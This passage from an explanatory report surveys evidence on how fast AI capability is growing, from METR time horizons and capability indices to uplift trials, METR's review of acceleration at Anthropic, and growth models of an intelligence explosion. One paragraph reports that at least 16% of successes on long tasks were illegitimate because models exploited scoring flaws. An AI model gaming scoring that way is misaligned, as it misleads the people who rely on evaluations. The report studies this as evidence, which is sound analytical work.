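Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. METR also calculates a horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR judged leading models likely to have horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. Those figures imply that k is about 0.9, so doubling the length of a task nearly halves the odds of success. The same curve would put the horizon for 99% success at about six minutes. That estimate is too far from most of the data to be reliable, but it shows why anyone who gave such a model two days' work would still need to check the result.

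A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for the tasks, and the AI may finish them in a fraction of that time. The tasks come from software engineering and AI research, and most have a result that a program can check, so the horizon doesn't apply to every job that takes a person 16 hours.

| Model | Year of release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
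| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. Progress then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert reports METR's fit for the period since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer pace at tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, compared with 3.3-fold growth a year at the seven-month rate.

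The speed-up surprised even close observers. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and a model released only two and a half months before it had reached five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but also cautioned against taking the 12 hours literally. METR had few very long tasks, and it had guessed rather than measured how long many of them take humans. The model also passed most of the tasks, so the results give little evidence of where its limit lies. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR insisted that its staff meant the warning about noise literally.

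Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the recorded successes illegitimate, typically because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. Another benchmark, WeirdML, gives a doubling time of about five months, similar to METR's, but horizons almost four times as long. The choice of tasks therefore seems to affect the growth rate less than it affects the length of the horizon.

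METR replaced its ageing task set in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly ...* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued on some abilities, but that models did worse where success was harder to define. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is close to what the AI Futures Project means by research taste, so a long time horizon in programming may be a poor guide to how near AI is to a superhuman AI researcher.

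### From twelve hours to a month

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, requires a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes almost 27 months, so a model with a one-month horizon would arrive in April 2028. At 129 days per doubling, it takes 490 days, and the model would arrive in June 2027.

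The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval.

| Starting horizon, February 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | December 2028 | November 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2028 | June 2027 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | November 2026 | July 2026 |

At the faster pace, uncertainty about where Opus 4.6 stood shifts the date by more than 15 months, while the choice of doubling time shifts the central date by only ten months. Both dates in the bottom row have already passed, so if the 66-hour estimate is right, the best models can already do a month's work with 50% success. Requiring 80% success adds a little over two doublings, which delays the dates by nine months at the faster pace or 15 months at the slower one.

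The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AI's gains in mathematics, and couldn't keep up that pace once this training took up a sizeable part of their computing budgets. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development would instead predict shorter doubling times.

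### Capability indices

A time horizon depends on one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method from educational testing. The method gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty on the same scale. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses for a related mathematics index, the chance of a correct answer is:

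1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Because easy and hard tests share a scale, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as results from enough other models connect the tests they took.

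The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, but GPT-5 isn't 15% more intelligent in any useful sense. Only the differences between scores matter, especially how many points the best models gain per year. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores in late 2026.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbolic curve, to the early part of each data series and checked how well each predicted the following months. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines fitted best overall, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved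 two to three times as fast as older models. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted almost as well, so Epoch couldn't tell from the data whether progress had moved to a faster steady pace or was still accelerating.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on those conditions. However, Epoch AI also had little early data for WeirdML. The three measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers. An index can therefore rise quickly while other abilities improve at the old rate.

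### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real projects at least as well as the freelancers whom clients paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

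Percentages like these are poor guides to how fast AI is improving. The odds of success grew tenfold when the rate rose from 2.5% to 21%, but less than threefold when it rose from 21% to 41.3%, a similar gain in percentage points. A model that is close to the required standard on many projects can pass a lot of them after a modest improvement, while progress on the last, hardest projects may look slow even if ability keeps rising steadily. The index also counts a nearly finished project as a failure, even if a client could fix it in an hour. On the other hand, freelance projects come with a written brief and a definite end, which much salaried work doesn't have.

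In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its own index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Human-level AI would have to pass a test like this in almost every profession, so on this evidence the leading models of late 2026 still fall short of it.

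### What the AI companies measure inside

AI companies can see how their own researchers use models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic tracks how much of its research work Claude does with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is closer to what forecasters want to know than any benchmark is, because it concerns the work that could start Good's feedback loop. But it is hard to interpret, partly because people have to decide what counts as high-level supervision. Claude's share would also rise if it took on many extra jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, even if none of the researchers' own work had been automated.

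*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success in October varied widely by kind of work, with 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the doubling understates the progress if they chose harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid the jobs that agents do badly.

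OpenAI's figures imply a time horizon of at most a few hours on real research tasks, far shorter than METR's benchmark gives for leading models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data and the ECI are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on the wrong charts.

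Part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. A researcher who knows a company's code can do in an hour what takes an outsider most of a day, so the same task counts as shorter when an insider sets the time. That could explain a several-fold gap, but hardly all of a 33-fold one. Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to assume that an AI with a benchmark horizon of 16 hours can do two days of a colleague's work. It is weaker evidence against the view that AI is improving fast, since OpenAI's own success rate doubled in seven months.

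Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also reports results from a recurring test in which a model has to make training code run faster. The code ran at about three times its original speed in the May 2025 test and about 52 times in April 2026.

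Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated how much more productive researchers become with eight times as much code. Kwa assumed that a line of code is still worth as much as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that researchers became more than twice as productive. Some colleagues at METR disagree. The result depends mostly on the assumption that each line kept its value, since AI can write long programs as easily as short ones.

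### Self-reports and randomised trials

Many estimates of AI's usefulness come from asking its users, who give high figures. Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with Mythos, one of its models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a natural reading of that claim, which is that Anthropic would be equally well off without AI if every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

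Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

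The trial covered experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how AI affects programmers now. Its more lasting result is that people who feel faster may actually be slower, which asking them would not have revealed. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it gave this as one reason the company's staff survey provided little evidence, along with the small sample and the way the questions were asked. METR still runs its own surveys, which it calls a flawed but useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap and can address questions that experiments can't.

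In a repeat of the trial, tasks now took about 18% less time with AI for programmers from the original study and about 4% less for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR (2026) thinks the true gain is likely to be larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those are probably the tasks where AI helps most. The trial also lacked data on the heaviest AI users. It needed a group that worked without AI, and by early 2026 too few programmers wanted to be in that group.

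METR's newest design compares two AI models and doesn't need a group working without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one easily scored task, and it can't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. But it provides experimental evidence that newer models bring real gains, at least on work of this kind.

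### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these measures are indirect evidence on whether AI is already making AI improve faster. In 2026 Anthropic let an outside organization, METR, study this question using its internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

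In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

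METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of calculation. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this drop. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the lower figure may be the misleading one. METR considers a wider range plausible than the confidence interval covers, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

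A faster pace might come from the company buying more chips rather than from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, a pace of 1.9 would fall to about 1.2 without AI's help. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025.

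Readers can't check the most important part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it did so to withhold confidential details that might help rival companies move faster. METR used its right to disclose that redactions had been made. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it. Outsiders therefore have one public curve and the judgement of a small independent team that saw much more of the evidence.

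The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two, which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said that they might already have crossed the threshold. A measurement that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 can't show whether the company has reached two.

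Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and calculates that a doubled pace implies a labour uplift of roughly ten (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelve. The two figures are close, but the staff's estimate may be unreliable, because the programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed.

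### Other explanations for the faster pace

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that dates from 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the ECI by company and suggests a different cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't. Each company seems to have sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

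This fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as older ones, and METR's view that AI wasn't the only cause in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR, after seeing the internal data, attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic withheld the data behind that judgement.

The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only Anthropic's released models, someone could argue that the Mythos model brought a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. Adding unreleased models makes this argument much harder to maintain, and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast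 as before also fits well.

If late adoption of reasoning training explains the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate in 2027, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance explains most of it, the line should steepen again that year, because each better model should help build the next one sooner.

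## Modelling what happens when AI does AI research

Once AI does the research, progress will keep speeding up only if AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of each new improvement. Forecasters usually work out whether it will with an equation economists developed for technological progress in general. Researchers know the equation's inputs so poorly that the same amount of software progress could take a year and a half or nine years.

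### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures quality by training efficiency, so A doubles when a given level of performance needs half as much training compute. E is research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how much each gets done.

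The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is 0.7, they make only about 1.6 times as much, because some duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, keeping a steady pace requires 2.7 times as many researchers for every doubling of quality.

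Under full automation, the extra researchers come from better software, which lets the same chips run more of them. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant, so research labour grows in proportion to software quality. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If the two are equal, it stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Forecasters usually express this condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. An r of 1.4 means that each doubling of total research effort brings 1.4 doublings of software quality. That increases the AI workforce by more than the next round of research requires.

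Ord instead uses r for the exponent of A, 1 + λ − β, in the equation for dA/dt after full automation. This exponent and the ratio λ/β cross 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they differ unless β is 1. With λ at 2.8 and β at 2, for example, the ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.8. All values of r below are the ratio λ/β.

### Estimating r from the history of AI

If software quality and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, though both are hard to measure. If a field's software quality doubled three times while its research effort doubled twice, its r would be 1.5.

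Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in three fields. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning are much less conclusive. One runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71, so both allow for either strong acceleration or progress that soon fades.

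Counting a field's papers gives only a rough measure of research effort, because fields borrow from one another. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some layers of a network. These owe a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers misses. If the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, total effort also grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher than the estimate. The data on software quality are no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field. They had to assume that progress was constant, although they suspect that reasoning models may have sped it up.

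They also tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from late 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, close to its share of research spending, and staff the remaining third. Research effort weighted this way grew slightly faster than software quality, which puts r at about 0.96. Both measures of effort are defensible, but they put language models on opposite sides of the threshold.

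Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high, because some gains credited to software may have depended on fast-growing compute. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only at high compute. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tool use, and including those would raise r.

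Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they call the evidence limited. Ho and Whitfill are more doubtful about their own numbers. They calculate that if research needs both labour and compute for experiments, all their estimates could fall by a factor of three, to below 1. They think more statistical analysis of past data would add little and that experiments would help more, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers.

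### Nine doublings in 17 months, 40 months or nine years

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference, 0.39, determines how fast progress accelerates. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress currently takes to double training efficiency. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine:

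4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of software progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table compares this with two other cases that start from the same 4.5 months, one where r is exactly 1 and one where λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0, so r is 0.7.

| | Months to 3 doublings (8×) | 6 doublings (64×) | 9 doublings (512×) | Length of the ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
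| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 11 | 15 | 17 | about two weeks |
| λ = β | 14 | 27 | 40 | 4.5 months |
| λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 | 17 | 48 | 107 | 2 years |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only six months apart, and most of the difference between them comes later. Someone with imperfect measurements would struggle to tell early in the process which case applied.

The value of 1.40 for λ is suspect because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either exponent alone. If the ratio stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, β becomes 0.72 and the difference between them shrinks to 0.28. Progress would then take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, so this correction changes the result only moderately.

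The length of the first doubling matters at least as much, because every later doubling scales with it. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, a tripling of efficiency each year, implies a first doubling of 7.6 months. With the original exponents, nine doublings would then take 29 months.

The tenfold speed-up also applies only to software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, software progress at ten times today's rate would make AI improve about five times as fast as it does now.

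The starting workforce could matter more than any of this. The calculation begins at today's pace, but a company that automated its research might suddenly have far more researchers. In the slowest case in the table, a tenfold increase in effective labour at the outset would multiply the pace by 10^0.7, or about five. Nine doublings would then take 21 months instead of 107, and the ninth would take about as long as a doubling takes today. An r below 1 therefore rules out growth that keeps accelerating, but it still allows a burst of progress that makes software several hundred times as efficient before it fades.

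Nobody has tested the equation on a jump of that kind. Economists have checked it against research workforces that grow by a few per cent a year. The equation also puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. As Ho and Whitfill point out, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments have to finish before others can begin.

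### Growth that comes in steps

The idea of ever shorter doublings predates the use of Jones's equation for AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected human-level AI between about 2022 and 2076, and considered what would happen if AI then took over making computers faster. Suppose computers double in speed every two years. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals in this endless series add up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite. In the growth equation, this is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

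Predictions that a quantity will reach infinity have a poor record. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. The curve had fitted the past well, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of the prediction.

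Ord identifies a more basic problem with using such curves for AI. In the growth equation, every improvement feeds back into research at once, but a company has to develop an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before the next round can benefit. Suppose an AI with ability A gains A² in each three-month round, starting from an ability of 1. Its ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after fifteen months, but it always remains finite. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², ability reaches infinity after three months, when the stepwise version has only doubled.

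Ord proves that stepwise growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if it meets two conditions. The rounds must shorten so fast that infinitely many of them take a finite total time, and ability must eventually pass every finite level. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so ability doesn't reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total is finite, and even gains that shrink from round to round can be enough.

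Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, because each generation takes half as long as the one before. But people can't design and manufacture a new chip in a second, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any important part of AI development can become arbitrarily fast. If each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last but generation times stop shrinking at some minimum, growth is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote. Ord regards this as the default form of an explosion.

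Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay to the growth equation, between when AI software improves and when the AI workforce benefits. Any such delay prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, whatever r is. With a delay of three months and Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39, the total number of doublings in AI software eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A company that put improvements to use sooner would see faster growth.

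Ord sketches how a whole intelligence explosion might go. At first people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth may become exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as improvements run out. In his account, the minimum generation time largely determines that higher rate. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training of a model and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

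The absence of an asymptote isn't very reassuring, because even if AI made research ten times as fast with no further acceleration, it would deliver a decade of progress every year.

### How precisely anyone could predict the date

The 17-month calculation has a single answer because it treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues instead modelled separate improvements that arrive at random times, more often as software gets better. They kept Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace. Whether growth explodes still depended on whether r exceeds 1, but randomness had a large effect on the timing.

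The results depend on how big each improvement is. In the table, the date of the explosion is when software quality would become infinite if nothing intervened.

| Each improvement raises software quality by | Average time to explosion | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
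| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Variation averages out over thousands of small improvements but not over a few large ones. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months is the average time for nine doublings when each improvement is a doubling. Nobody has measured how big a typical improvement is, but Epoch AI found a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, which suggests that at least some are large.

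As the explosion approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in calendar time but not relative to the time remaining. If each improvement doubles software quality, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 90% range always runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times. If a safety measure takes twelve months to put in place and has to be ready in time with 95% probability, work on it must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months, which is longer than the 4.5 months at which the calculation starts.

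Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error. This observer knows the starting pace and sees every improvement arrive. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves ten more months on average. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17 months and leave less than two months. Real observers see model releases and benchmark scores, often late, so they would probably need longer.

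All these results treat r as known. To illustrate the effect of uncertainty about r, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to infinity is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average is infinite because r could be only just above 1, and growth would then accelerate too slowly to matter for a very long time. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts, but the figures do show that uncertainty about r can delay the date by far more than bad luck in the timing of discoveries.

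### More AI researchers or better ones

The equation E = kA describes a growing number of AI researchers, all about equally good, so Ord calls the process in these models a labour explosion. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires each AI to be more intelligent than the last, so one can happen without the other. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would arguably change very little.

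Chan and colleagues suggest that the equation may also cover rising ability, if doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. A much better researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the feedback would be stronger than in the usual models. But intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, which would make r lower. There is little evidence on either point.

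*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives progress in capability and progress in efficiency separate roles. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on them with a given amount of compute.

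Each kind of progress has its own returns, which play the part of r:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Growth explodes only if the returns to efficiency and capability both exceed 1. Efficiency alone isn't enough because people would still have to do the remaining tasks at human speed, nor is capability alone, because the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

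Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and capability returns of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of the values drawn, but 85% of simulations produced one when it was in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so forecasters would learn more from better data on it than from better data on everything else in the model combined.

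The capability estimate is probably less secure than it looks. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons and an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length. METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks with checkable results, on which models do better than on vaguer ones. Ord makes the more general point that an infinite time horizon would only mean that an AI was perfectly reliable at that type of task. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. If AI is slower to master the vaguer parts of research than METR's tasks suggest, capability could be the limit instead.

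### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Most of these calculations begin after full automation, which hasn't happened. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the feedback is now. Their starting measure is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when software quality rises by 1%.

Better software affects that rate by changing how hard the next improvement is to find and by making AI more useful in finding it. Cunningham and colleagues add these two effects. If the total is above 1%, progress would keep accelerating even if the company added no more chips or staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. With full automation and E = kA, the total is (1 − β + λ)%, so acceleration is again self-sustaining if λ exceeds β. Before full automation, the second effect is usually weaker because people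 still do part of the work.

To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the actual figure has been about 9%, and has risen recently. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so the true figure is lower if engineers still overestimate the benefit, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

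This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. AI can make research faster while the company keeps adding chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the acceleration would continue if those additions stopped, and their estimate suggests it wouldn't yet.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI could become steadily better at making training runs cheaper without improving as fast at medicine, law or management. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the abilities that feed back into AI research from those that matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop could then run quickly inside AI companies while their customers noticed much less.

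Crossing the 15% threshold also would not determine how far the acceleration goes. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range of ability cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on returns at levels no AI has reached. The feedback could strengthen as AI takes over the tasks people still do, or weaken as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

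## Finding what could hold the acceleration back

The parts of AI research that speed up least can limit how much the whole speeds up. Suppose building a new model takes 100 days of work, and AI makes 90% of that work 100 times faster but leaves the other 10% unchanged. The faster part now takes 0.9 days and the unchanged part still takes 10, so the whole becomes about 9 times faster. Even if AI did the faster part instantly, the remaining 10 days would limit the speedup to tenfold. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on what the slow part is and how long it stays slow.

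### Tasks that resist automation

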